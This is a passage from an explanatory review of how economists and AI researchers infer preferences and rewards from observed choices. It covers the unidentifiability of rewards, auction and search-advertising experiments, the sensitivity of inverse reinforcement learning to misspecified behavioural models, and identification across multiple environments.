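| Total cost | Single payment | Instalments | Late payment |
| Size of each payment | Instalments | Single payment | Late payment |
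| Cash left this month | Late payment | Instalments | Single payment |

If the authority uses only the forms that emphasise cost and payment size, the taxpayer never pays late when another option is available. The rule therefore ranks both other options above late payment, but neither above the other. If the authority adds the form that emphasises cash, the rule no longer ranks any option above another, because the taxpayer chooses each option over each of the others on at least one form.

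The observer can restore part of the ranking by excluding the form about cash as misleading. Bernheim and Rangel allow this, but they want observers to state such judgements openly and, where possible, justify them by objective criteria. They accept that observers can't always decide from choices alone which frames to exclude. For example, if someone prefers x when choosing a day in advance and y when choosing at the time, we can say that people judge more clearly in advance or that they appreciate a reward properly only when it is close.

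The rule has some attractive properties. It never produces a circular ranking, even when the person's choices are circular. If the person picks an option in some relevant frame, the rule also never ranks any other available option above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this second property ranks more options.

But never overruling a choice leaves a lot undecided. If a new form changes people's choices without changing their options, the rule can't classify the change as an improvement, however confusing the old form was. It is also nearly silent about long-term decisions by people who give extra weight to the present. Take someone who gives everything after today 5% less weight than today, but doesn't discount the future in any other way. Under Bernheim and Rangel's formula, a plan that yields a payoff of 4 in 30 days ranks above one that yields 1 on the same day only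 if

4 × 0.95³⁰ > 1 × 0.95.

The left side is about 0.86, so it doesn't. The rule covers every sequence of daily decisions the person might face, and in some of them temptation leads to the smaller payoff. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that without further restrictions, their rule may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

### Which replies answer the theorem

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that many observers don't need to separate the planner from the reward. A tax authority that wants to know what people will do at a 10% inspection rate needs only the policy, and all six taxpayers in the earlier table behave identically. The theorem therefore matters to fewer observers, but it still matters to anyone who wants to advise the taxpayer. It can also matter for prediction, because real observers know only part of the policy. If the authority began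 publishing the true inspection rate, we would expect the rational taxpayer to carry on as before and the overconfident one to stop evading unless the rate was below 5%. The authority could check this prediction later, but it couldn't check in the same way which action was better for the taxpayer.

Another reply is that we can use evidence other than choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence, and she matches his bet. She may want to win money and judge from her cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he is ahead. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she matched bets when she expected to win or to lose. Such evidence falls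 outside the theorem, which concerns only what a person does. But we would still have to assume that a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled even in this way.

Surveys of happiness have a similar problem. Kőszegi and Rabin note that people tend to report being less satisfied when their neighbours are better off, although in experiments they seldom pay to stop others from getting ahead of them. The surveys may reveal envy that people don't act on, but only if the answers measure well-being, and Bernheim argues that attempts to measure well-being directly face serious conceptual difficulties. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions the difficulty of identifying rewards from demonstrations as one reason for AI developers to ask people for feedback instead. But the theorem applies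 to feedback too, because answering a question is also behaviour, and the reversed taxpayer would give the same answers as the rational one.

The only complete answer is to accept the theorem and add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and no amount of observation can supply them. People must already share some of them, because they judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time and often agree. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes how economists increasingly take this approach, modelling both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to unwise decisions.

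Experimental evidence suggests that many people share some of these assumptions. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which standard rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, many participants changed the choices to fit the rule. But Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

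Weak assumptions are enough to rule out the most absurd explanations. If we assume that taxpayers would rather not get caught and generally try to get what they want, we can exclude the reversed, indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy taxpayers. But the overconfident taxpayer fits both assumptions, so we still can't tell whether F is 3 or 19. For that, we would have to assume or find out what taxpayers believe about inspections, and people are much less likely to agree about that than about whether taxpayers dislike being punished.

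## How far off are the estimates when the behavioural model is wrong?

An observer who assumes that taxpayers are rational when they are overconfident estimates F at 3 instead of 19. No behavioural model is exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives slightly wrong payoffs or very wrong ones. Economists have mostly studied this with experiments, and the errors they found are often tolerable. AI researchers have relied more on theorems, some of them alarming, and on simulations.

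In a laboratory, researchers can assign each participant a monetary payoff, estimate the participant's preferences without using it, and compare the estimate with the assigned payoff. The test is imperfect because participants may care about things other than the money.

### Sealed-bid auctions with known values

*Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?* (Bajari and Hortacsu, 2003) uses bids from an experiment by Douglas Dyer, John Kagel and Dan Levin. Eighteen MBA students bid in first-price auctions in which each student's value was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $30. For each value, a student submitted one bid to be used if there were three bidders and another if there were six.

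These are the same auctions as in the earlier example, where the equilibrium was to bid two thirds of one's value with three bidders and five sixths with six. The students bid more, on average about 82% of their value with three bidders and 87% with six. Compared with the equilibrium bid, this lost them an average of only 36 cents per auction with three bidders and 5 cents with six.

Bidding mistakes that lose a bidder little money can still mislead an observer. A student with a value of $20 typically bid about $16.30 against two rivals. The equilibrium formula adds half the bid to estimate the value, which gives $24.50, or 22% too much. Against five rivals, the same student bid about $17.40, and the formula adds only a fifth, which gives $20.90. The error is smaller with more rivals because bidders shade their bids less, so the observer has less shading to correct for.

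Bajari and Hortacsu tried four models: equilibrium with risk-neutral bidders, equilibrium with risk-averse bidders, logit QRE, and a learning model in which bidders estimate their chances of winning from past auctions they have seen. They also tried a version of the risk-neutral model that allows bidders to differ. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and true shares of values below each amount.

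| Model | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral equilibrium, identical bidders | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Risk-neutral equilibrium, bidders who differ | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Risk-averse equilibrium | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Learning from past auctions | 13.2 | 5.0 |
| Logit QRE | 11.8 | 10.5 |

With six bidders, every model except QRE did reasonably well. With three, the standard equilibrium model estimated many values at between $30 and $40, although no true value was above $30. Bajari and Hortacsu report that the average bid was 30% below the bidder's value and that this model estimated the gap at 18%. They seem to have swapped the two figures, because a model that overestimates values must also overestimate how far bids fall below them, and students who bid 82% of their value were bidding 18% below it.

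The risk-averse model did best, but its measure of risk aversion did not come from the bids. The procedure for estimating risk aversion from the bids gave implausible results for two of the three groups, so Bajari and Hortacsu set everyone's risk aversion to 0.5, a typical figure from earlier experiments. With that figure, the formula adds a quarter of the bid instead of half, which turns the $16.30 bid into a value of $20.40. Someone studying real auctions may not have such a figure. It is also unclear whether the students were risk-averse, because most of them appeared less risk-averse with six bidders than with three.

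Bajari and Hortacsu prefer the version that allows bidders to differ, in which each bidder knows how each rival tends to bid. They discovered this version by accident. It greatly improved the three-bidder estimates, but the result deserves some caution because it is hard to see why. When bids are spread fairly evenly from zero, the adjusted formula still raises most bids by about half, even if some rivals bid higher than others. The reported estimates are closer to the result of raising bids by a fifth, which would be right for five rivals rather than two.

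QRE did badly even though its main attraction is that it allows for mistakes. It estimated the highest value at about $38 with three bidders, and the lowest at about $8 with six, when the true limits were $30 and $0. Low bids almost never win against five rivals, so a bidder with a low value loses practically nothing by choosing one low bid over another. Logit choice therefore predicts that such a bidder will bid almost at random. But these students bid close to their values and never above them. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey had found that QRE combined with risk aversion described auction bids well, but they knew the bidders' values. When Bajari and Hortacsu had to estimate the values too, the same combination fitted very poorly.

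One student's estimated values were 1.23 times the assigned ones with both three and six bidders. Bajari and Hortacsu suggest that this student may have got a thrill from winning. If so, the estimates are arguably right, because the thrill was part of what winning was worth to the student and the assigned values left it out.

### Search advertising with known values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested Nekipelov and colleagues' low-regret method on 120 people who played advertisers in groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, and players could change their bids at any time. Each player was randomly assigned a value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. The best of the five ad positions attracted a click 38% of the time and the worst 2%.

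Half the groups used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment rule, under which bidding one's true value is always best. The other half used the generalised second-price (GSP) rule, which is common in real search advertising and has no strategy that is always best. Players never settled into an equilibrium under either rule, and they changed their bids increasingly often. Without adjustments to the bids, only 13% of the GSP auctions were consistent with the equilibrium economists usually assume.

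Nisan and Noti used the last 750 auctions to estimate what a click was worth to each player. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error as a percentage of the true value.

| Payment rule | Method | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Lowest regret | 23.4% |
| VCG | Average bid, assuming that players bid their values | 23.4% |
| GSP | Lowest regret | 25.5% |
| GSP | Best response to the usual distribution of rival bids | 28.9% |
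| GSP | Equilibrium | 30.6% |

The low-regret method did at least as well as the alternatives while assuming less, although under GSP only its advantage over the equilibrium method was statistically significant. But none of the methods was very accurate. Guessing the middle value, 33, for every player would have given a typical error of about 31%. That comparison is a little unfair, since an observer in the field wouldn't know the middle value, but it shows how much noise there was.

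Under VCG, the low-regret method's typical error was around 40% for players with the lowest value and 13% for those with the highest. The lowest-value players also played worst, losing more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while the highest-value players lost less than 6%. A player whose clicks are worth little should accept a bad position, but Nisan and Noti suggest that players found this frustrating and kept trying to win. These players therefore bid as if a click were worth more than it was, and under GSP the low-regret method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average.

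Since the values were random, the players' abilities or education can't explain this. Nekipelov and colleagues thought that the Bing advertisers with high regret were still learning. In the experiment, regret did fall at first, but it stayed high for low-value players long after the others had improved. If real advertisers behave the same way, the method will overestimate what clicks are worth to those who value them least.

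Nisan and Noti found that correcting for this bias made the estimates much more accurate. But they calculated the correction from the true values, so it shows only how much an observer could gain by knowing the bias in advance. An observer who doesn't know the true values can average all the possible values, giving more weight to those with lower regret, rather than choosing the single value with the lowest regret. This also reduced the errors significantly.

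### Predicting bids at Bing

Outside the laboratory nobody knows the true values, but researchers can check whether estimated values help predict what people do next. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, did this with two weeks of Bing data on thousands of advertisers. They first estimated the value of a click to each advertiser with a low-regret method. They then assumed that each advertiser moves its bid every hour in the direction that would have increased its profit in the previous hour, and estimated the step sizes from the data.

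They compared this learning model with a best-response model and with standard forecasting programs that use only past bids. In the ordinary test, the methods learned from the first 90% of an advertiser's bids and predicted the rest. In a harder test, they learned from an advertiser's night-time bids and predicted bids on days when that advertiser bid significantly more. The table shows the average error, excluding outliers.

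| Method | Ordinary test | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual learning with an estimated value per click | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best response to the previous hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Random forest, from past bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Neural network, from past bids | 11.7% | 22.6% |
| Prophet, a forecasting program from Facebook | 11.4% | 19.1% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the ordinary test required longer forecasts. Within each column, the results support economists' usual argument that past bids are a good guide while conditions stay the same, but estimated payoffs are more useful when conditions change. The results also suggest that assuming the wrong kind of rationality makes forecasts considerably less accurate. An advertiser that best-responds every hour would change its bid much more sharply than real advertisers do.

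Part of the learning model's advantage in the harder test came from better information. Unlike the forecasting programs, it was given the number of clicks each possible bid would have brought during the day and what those clicks would have cost. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave the neural network similar information, its error was only slightly higher than the learning model's. The auction's rules also stayed the same from night to day, whereas economists most want to rely on estimated payoffs when the rules change.

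Noti and Syrgkanis also added a second motive to the learning model, a preference about how prominently the advertisement appears. In the ordinary test, this reduced the median error from 9.3% to 7.8% and improved the predictions for 68% of advertisers. So the original model probably left out something many advertisers care about, even though it predicted bids fairly well.

### Which errors the logit model tolerates

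The observer in the auction experiments wanted one number per person, but in IRL the observer usually wants a whole reward function. Skalse and Abate warn in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that if small errors in the behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, the problem may be insurmountable in practice.

Some errors in the behavioural model are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that an observer who wrongly assumes logit choice will still infer rewards with the right optimal policy, as long as in every state the agent sometimes takes each action and takes the best one most often, whatever the exact frequencies. An observer who assumes that the agent is perfectly rational has no such guarantee, and must treat every mistake as evidence of what the agent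 wants.

An observer who uses the wrong precision also ranks all policies correctly, but the theorem guarantees this only in the conditions where the observer watched the agent. In the tax example, changing λ from 1 to 2 changed F from about 8.5 to 5.8. Both values imply that complying is better than evading at the observed inspection rate of 25%. If the rate fell to 12%, complying would still be better with an F of 8.5, but evading would be better with an F of 5.8.

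### A wrong discount factor

In 2023, Skalse and Abate showed that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead the observer to infer the wrong optimal policy. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that even a small error need not lead to a similar policy, as they had earlier presumed it would.

Suppose someone can renovate a flat, which has a reward of −91 this year and 100 next year. Doing nothing is worth 0. Their discount factor is 0.9, so renovating is worth −91 + 90 = −1. With a precision of 1, they renovate 27% of the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 needs rewards that satisfy

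reward this year + 0.95 × reward next year = −1.

If the observer knows that next year's reward is 100, they will infer that this year's is −96, when it is really −91. Suppose the observer advises the person and thinks that 0.95 is the right weight to give next year. With the true rewards, renovating is worth −91 + 95 = 4, so it is a good idea, but with the inferred rewards it is worth −96 + 95 = −1, so the observer advises against it.

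Basing the advice on the person's own discount factor doesn't solve the problem, because other rewards also fit the equation. For example, rewards of 94 this year and −100 next year fit it, as if the person enjoyed the building work and hated the result. With a discount factor of 0.9, these rewards make renovating worth 4, when it is really worth −1.

A nearly correct assumption also helps little in the worst case. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.901 instead of 0.9, the error is only a thousandth of next year's reward, but the model doesn't limit how large that reward can be. Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different discount factors, however close, the inferred reward can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward. Their measure of distance compares how two rewards rank every possible policy, and runs from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite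 one. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. The result applies to perfectly rational agents as well as to logit choice and maximum-entropy IRL.

Published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely. Economists often assume a value, but the theorem shows that they can't treat a small error in it as harmless unless they know something about the rewards.

The same thing happens with transitions. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, a robot on a slippery grid tries to move right and is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose the reward is 1 for each of these moves. A reward of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal has the same average. With matching rewards for going left, both sets of rewards explain everything the robot does on the slippery grid. But if the floor were dry and the robot always went straight, it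 would go right under the first set and left under the second.

### Agents who hardly care

Skalse and Abate also consider an observer who has the right parameters but a slightly wrong model of the agent's policy. They prove that if a behavioural model is continuous, as logit choice is, two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders can produce policies that differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

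When a taxpayer is nearly indifferent between evading and complying, a tiny bias in how they choose is enough to make the observer infer the wrong preference. With a precision of 1, the taxpayer evades 50.25% of the time if evading is worth 0.01 more than complying, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less.

This result is less serious than it sounds. The taxpayer barely cares which action is better, so bad advice would leave them only 0.01 worse off. This is the largest possible error under the theorem because errors are measured relative to what is at stake. Skalse and Abate point out that excluding very small rewards doesn't avoid the problem, since a reward function can be large and still give the agent little reason to prefer one policy to another. For example, most of it might consist of shaping bonuses that cancel out. But in such cases too, we can tell from the agent's choices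 that little depends on them. The theorem about discount factors is more worrying, because the stakes can be high there.

### Conditions that limit the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result applies to agents who choose from a continuous range of actions. For any set of observed actions, there is an agent who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one.

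Suppose an observer sees someone pick the number 0.9 from the range 0 to 1, and concludes that the person likes high numbers. The person might really like low numbers but have an odd attraction to numbers within a millionth of 0.9. This range is so narrow that the attraction hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but it can still make 0.9 the most likely choice. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to coincide with exactly the actions the observer happened to see.

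Their optimistic result rules out such agents by assuming that choice probabilities respond smoothly to rewards, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

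average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. It compares the agent's true choice probabilities with those in the observer's model, averaged over the states that the agent visits. The number c is larger when choices depend more strongly on the reward. A better model reduces the formula's upper limit on the typical error, and cutting the divergence to a quarter halves that limit.

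The guarantee can be too weak to be useful. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence when the observer assumes the wrong discount factor. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the bound is 40. Even a model that gives each action a probability of one half has a divergence of only 0.69 from an agent who always takes the same action.

The simulations in the same paper are more encouraging. In one, an agent had to cross a grid with pools of lava to reach a goal, and the observer had to work out how much the goal was worth. Some agents were short-sighted, and others underestimated how often they would slip. In another simulation, the agent landed a spacecraft in the video game Lunar Lander, and the observer had to infer the landing pad's location from how the agent flew. In each case, small errors in the model of the agent led to small errors in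 the estimate.

Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people, then tested a series of models that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation itself. Models closer to the imitation gave more accurate estimates of the pad's location. This is good evidence that estimates improve as a model gets closer to how people actually behave. But researchers who don't already know how people behave may improve one part of a model and leave a more important error in another.

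Skalse and Abate criticise the optimistic result on several grounds. It assumes that only one reward fits the data, which is rarely true in IRL. It doesn't establish how often strong log-concavity holds, and Hong and colleagues themselves describe a simple navigation problem where it fails. It also measures the numerical distance between two reward functions, but rewards that are numerically close can make opposite actions optimal.

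### When a bias reveals more than rationality

In their 2021 paper *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated agents with various biases and measured how much probability an observer gave to the true reward after watching them. An observer who treated a biased agent as rational apart from random noise sometimes did worse than one who ignored the agent's behaviour. A consistent bias looks like strong evidence for the wrong reward, so the observer becomes more and more confident in it.

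A known bias can help the observer, as in the earlier example of the dangerous hole, and simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that this is common. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and 64 possible rewards. Every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some strength at which the agent's behaviour was more informative than rational behaviour. The most informative behaviour came from agents who were too optimistic about their luck.

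Short-sightedness can help in the same way. In a driving example, only a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, while rational drivers merge the same way whether or not they like speed.

An observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength slightly wrong still inferred the agent's preferences better than one who assumed random noise. This seems to conflict with the theorem about discount factors, where a slight error about how impatient the agent is could ruin the inference.

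### Why the evidence seems to conflict

In their theorems, Skalse and Abate count a behavioural model as unreliable if it fails badly for even one reward, however rare. They suggest studying likely rewards as a next step. Experiments, by contrast, measure the typical error for the people who took part, and can't rule out much larger errors for other people. Even within Nisan and Noti's experiment, errors were about three times as large for low-value players as for high-value players.

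In most of the experiments, the observer also knows much more about the payoffs than the theorems assume. In an auction, losing is worth nothing, the price is in money, and the only unknown is what the good is worth. Hong and colleagues leave only one number unknown in each simulation, and Chan and colleagues allow only 64 possible rewards. These restrictions rule out most of the strange alternative payoffs that the theorems depend on.

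In the renovation example, the error is small if the observer already knows that this year's reward is −91 and has to infer only next year's. With the wrong discount factor of 0.95, the observer infers 94.7 instead of 100, an error of about 5%, and can no longer conclude that the person enjoys building work and hates the result. An error of 5% can still reverse a close decision. It does so here if the observer gives next year a weight of 0.95, but the person then loses only 4. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

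The size of the error also depends on how far the observer's predictions go beyond the data. When predictions stay close to the data, a wrong model's mistakes can cancel out. For example, the student with a value of $20 bids $16.30 against two rivals. The equilibrium model overestimates the value at $24.50 but also assumes that the student bids two thirds of it, so it correctly predicts a bid of $16.30 in the next three-bidder auction.

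The mistakes stop cancelling when the number of bidders changes. With five rivals, the model predicts a bid of five sixths of $24.50, or about $20.40, which is more than the good is worth to the student. The student bid about $17.40. An observer who knew nothing about payoffs and predicted another bid of $16.30 would have been closer. In the Bing data, estimated payoffs predicted better than extrapolation when conditions changed, but the learning model used there described advertisers' behaviour fairly well. Students in three-bidder auctions didn't bid as the equilibrium model assumes, but an observer who could check the model only against those auctions would have seen nothing wrong with its predictions.

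## Does observing agents in more situations settle the question?

Observing people under different conditions can help distinguish between preferences that fit the same behaviour. In the tax example, logit choice left two explanations for an evasion rate of 20%: a precision of 1 with F about 8.5, or a precision of 2 with F about 5.8. Suppose that in a second town, inspectors visit 40% of the time instead of 25%. Under the first explanation, 5.6% of taxpayers there would evade, compared with 3.2% under the second, so the observer can use the town's evasion rate to tell the two apart.

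At an inspection rate of q, evading is worth 1 − q − qF, so

log-odds of evading = λ − λ(1 + F) × q.

This is a straight line in q. Its height at q = 0 is λ, and once λ is known, the slope gives F. Data from two towns are enough to fit the line, and data from a third can test it. For example, if λ is 1 and F is 8.5, evasion should be about 0.9% in a town with a 60% inspection rate.

### What has to stay the same

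The calculation assumes that F and λ are the same in every town, and that taxpayers know their own town's inspection rate. It can fail if either assumption is even slightly wrong. Suppose 5.6% of taxpayers in the second town evade. The observer concludes that λ is 1 and F is 8.5. But the data also fit a λ of 2 if F is 5.8 in the first town and 5.0 in the second, perhaps because the neighbours there are more forgiving, or if F is 5.8 in both towns but taxpayers in the second think the inspection rate is 36%.

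It therefore matters why the inspection rates differ. If the tax authority sends more inspectors to places where people don't much mind getting caught, F will differ between the towns. It would be better if the rates differed only because the second town is closer to the inspectors' office. Distance from the office would then change the inspection rate but not what taxpayers want, so it would serve as an exclusion restriction, like a firm's distance from a market in the entry games.

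The number of bidders plays this role in auctions. Guerre and colleagues could separate risk aversion from high values by comparing auctions with different numbers of bidders, provided that the values had the same distribution in each. But this works only for explanations that predict different responses to competition. Suppose bidders care only about expected profit but are pessimistic, and think that beating one rival is as hard as beating two really is. They act as if G(b) were G(b)², and the formula for their values becomes

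v = b + ½ × G(b) / [(N − 1) g(b)].

This is the formula for risk-averse bidders with a = ½, whatever the number of bidders. Both explanations give the same inferred values, but some of their predictions differ. For example, publishing past bids might correct the pessimism and so lower future bids, but it wouldn't make anyone less risk-averse.

Aryal and Kim (2015), in *Empirical Relevance of Ambiguity in First Price Auction Models*, study bidders who don't know how their rivals' values are distributed and bid as if the worst plausible distribution were true. They find that even when the number of bidders varies for unrelated reasons, a researcher can't tell such bidders from ordinary ones by their bids without restricting the form of the utility function. They distinguish the two by assuming a common form and limiting how pessimistic bidders can be about the lowest values, which excludes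 the example above. In their simulations, ignoring pessimism made the squared error in the estimated distribution of values roughly four to twenty times larger. A seller who used the bad estimates to set a reserve price lost only about 3% of revenue.

Incomplete records can also limit how much an observer learns from variation. *Identification in Auctions with Truncated Transaction Prices* (2025) describes auctions where the observer sees only some of the sale prices. In this setting, comparing auctions with different numbers of bidders generally leaves a finite list of possible answers.

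### Experimenters who choose the environment

An experimenter who can design the situations can learn more about an agent's preferences than an observer who has to find them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an agent, such as a mouse in a maze, that always acts optimally. The mouse takes the shortest route to a square x, and passes through another square y if that doesn't lengthen the trip. It may care only about x, or it may like y a little as well. The experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the mouse goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, it likes both, and the experimenter can use the distances to estimate roughly how much.

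Suppose the experimenter can make any action lead to any state. Amin and Singh's method first uses a knockout tournament to find the best state. For each pair of states, the agent starts in one and chooses whether to stay or move to the other, and the state it prefers goes through to the next round. A similar tournament finds the worst state. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, as in the earlier example of tea and the coin toss.

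The experimenter can test all the states at once, and each test halves the range of possible rewards for each state, so few environments are needed. With 100 states, about 20 environments are enough to find every reward to within 1% of the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. The rewards' zero point and scale remain unknown, and no experiment can rule out the possibility that the agent is indifferent to every outcome.

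Few experimenters have this much control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Their best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. When several mazes are allowed, their method chooses each new maze to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible in the worst case. They prove that this method needs only modestly more mazes than the best possible plan.

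Adding a reward is often easier than changing the environment. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), an assistant sets a person tasks with known rewards and observes how the person acts when these are added to their existing preferences. If the person leaves a state when the task adds 0.3 to its reward but stays when the task adds 0.4, the state must be worth between 0.3 and 0.4 less to them than the alternative. The known rewards also provide a unit for measuring the person's preferences.

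If the assistant can't choose the tasks, it may never learn the person's rewards. Amin and colleagues prove that it can still limit its mistakes, as long as the person shows it the right behaviour whenever it does noticeably worse than they would have. The maximum number of mistakes grows a little faster than the square of the number of states. The assistant learns nothing from a familiar task but can already do it well, and it is likely to learn something from an unfamiliar one.

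### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues show that for agents who follow logit choice, two environments can be enough. In the engine example, the manager's choices did not reveal D, the value of having a good engine rather than a worn one, but each possible D implied a different response to the new lubricant. An observer who sees the manager's choices with the lubricant can therefore infer D. The observer could also watch a second manager with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9.

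| Value of D for the first manager | Worn engines replaced with the lubricant | Worn engines replaced by the less patient manager |
|---|---|---|
| −0.59 | 28% | 55% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.61 | 85% | 37% |

A less patient manager replaces engines less often if D is 1.61, because replacement is then an investment, and slightly more often if D is −0.59, because the manager then enjoys replacing worn engines.

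In general, each environment gives an equation for the reward of every action in every state, and the reward is the same in both. Subtracting one set of equations from the other removes the rewards and leaves only the unknown values of the states. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if

w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)]

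can hold for every state and action only when w₁ or w₂ is the same in every state. Here w₁ and w₂ are any numbers assigned to the states, and E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state in each environment. Roughly, this means that no shaping bonuses can go unnoticed in both environments. If the condition holds, the two policies determine the rewards up to a constant.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how to check this condition with a simple calculation on the transition probabilities, and proves that the rewards are identified only if it holds. When only the discount factors differ, the actions must have sufficiently different effects on the next state. If replacing an engine did not change its state, a patient manager and an impatient one would behave identically.

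The same paper proves that some ambiguities remain no matter how many environments we observe. Suppose the price of fuel changes regardless of what the manager does. Adding 10 to the reward for every action in months when fuel is expensive changes none of his choices, so however many managers we observe, we cannot tell whether the reward includes the extra 10. This ambiguity is harmless unless we want to know how much he would pay to avoid expensive fuel.

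Demonstrations can be expensive, particularly when a skilled person has to operate a robot. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) therefore presents a method that chooses environments as it goes. It tries each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the rewards, then picks whichever should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In tests, it needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods did to learn rewards that worked equally well across environments. The main guarantee assumes that the expert follows logit choice with a known precision. If that assumption is wrong, there is an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour.

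All these results also assume that the observer knows the discount factors, which is worrying given how much damage a slight error in them can do.

### How much variation is enough

Two environments can satisfy the condition and still be too similar to be useful. Suppose the second town inspects 26% of the time rather than 40%. A precision of 1 then predicts 18.5% evasion there, and a precision of 2 predicts 17.9%. Even if the observer knows the first town's evasion rate exactly, they need about 17,000 tax returns from the second town for this gap to be twice the standard error. With a 40% inspection rate, a few hundred are enough.

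*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) studies firms that look ahead and compete. An observer of these firms can look for changes in where actions lead, as with the lubricant, or changes in how rivals behave. Liu and Lin caution that "Identified is not the same as measured". In the stag hunt, watching a hunter with one partner gave the equation 0.89x − 0.11y ≈ 2.6, where x is the advantage of stag if the partner hunts stag and y is the advantage of hare if the partner hunts hare. With a partner who hunts stag half the time, the same hunter's choices would give 0.5x − 0.5y = 1, and the two equations together give x = 3 and y = 1.

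Liu and Lin prove that when payoffs can take any form, variation in rivals' behaviour and variation in transition probabilities cannot replace each other. Even with only two states, two actions for the firm and two for its rival, the observer needs at least three patterns of rival behaviour and two sets of transition probabilities. Payoffs are very hard to measure when the patterns of rival behaviour are similar. Making the patterns ten times more alike multiplies the amount of data needed by about 100 if each rival affects the firm's profit separately, and by about 10,000 if the effect depends on what two rivals do together. Extra variation in the transition probabilities doesn't help with this.

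Real markets may offer very little of the variation researchers need. Liu and Lin looked at 241 US routes where both American Airlines and Southwest appear in the data. Southwest was active 95.4% of the time, so they had little chance to see how American behaves without it. Some effects of Southwest's presence on American's payoffs were identified in principle, but the confidence interval for even the best-measured effect was about six times as wide as the whole range of behaviour in the data. Narrowing it to that range would take roughly 35 times as much information.

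### Paying the players

An observer who can't find enough variation in a game may be able to create it. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers an observer who can pay players according to what they do. The players only need to have low regret, like the search advertisers in Nekipelov and colleagues' study. They needn't be in equilibrium or even know their own payoffs at the start.

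The simplest plan, raising the payment for an action until the player switches to it, can fail because a learning player also reacts to past payments and may switch late. A player that has done better than any fixed action would have can also choose badly for some time without building up regret, so its choices during that time reveal nothing about its preferences.

Zhang and colleagues instead change the payments a little in every round, lowering the payment for the action the player just took and raising the payments for the others. If action A is worth 0.7 to the player and B is worth 0.3, the average payment for B ends up 0.4 higher than for A. If the gap were smaller, the player would learn to favour A, and the observer would move more money to B. The observer can therefore infer the differences in payoffs, in units of money, from the average payments.

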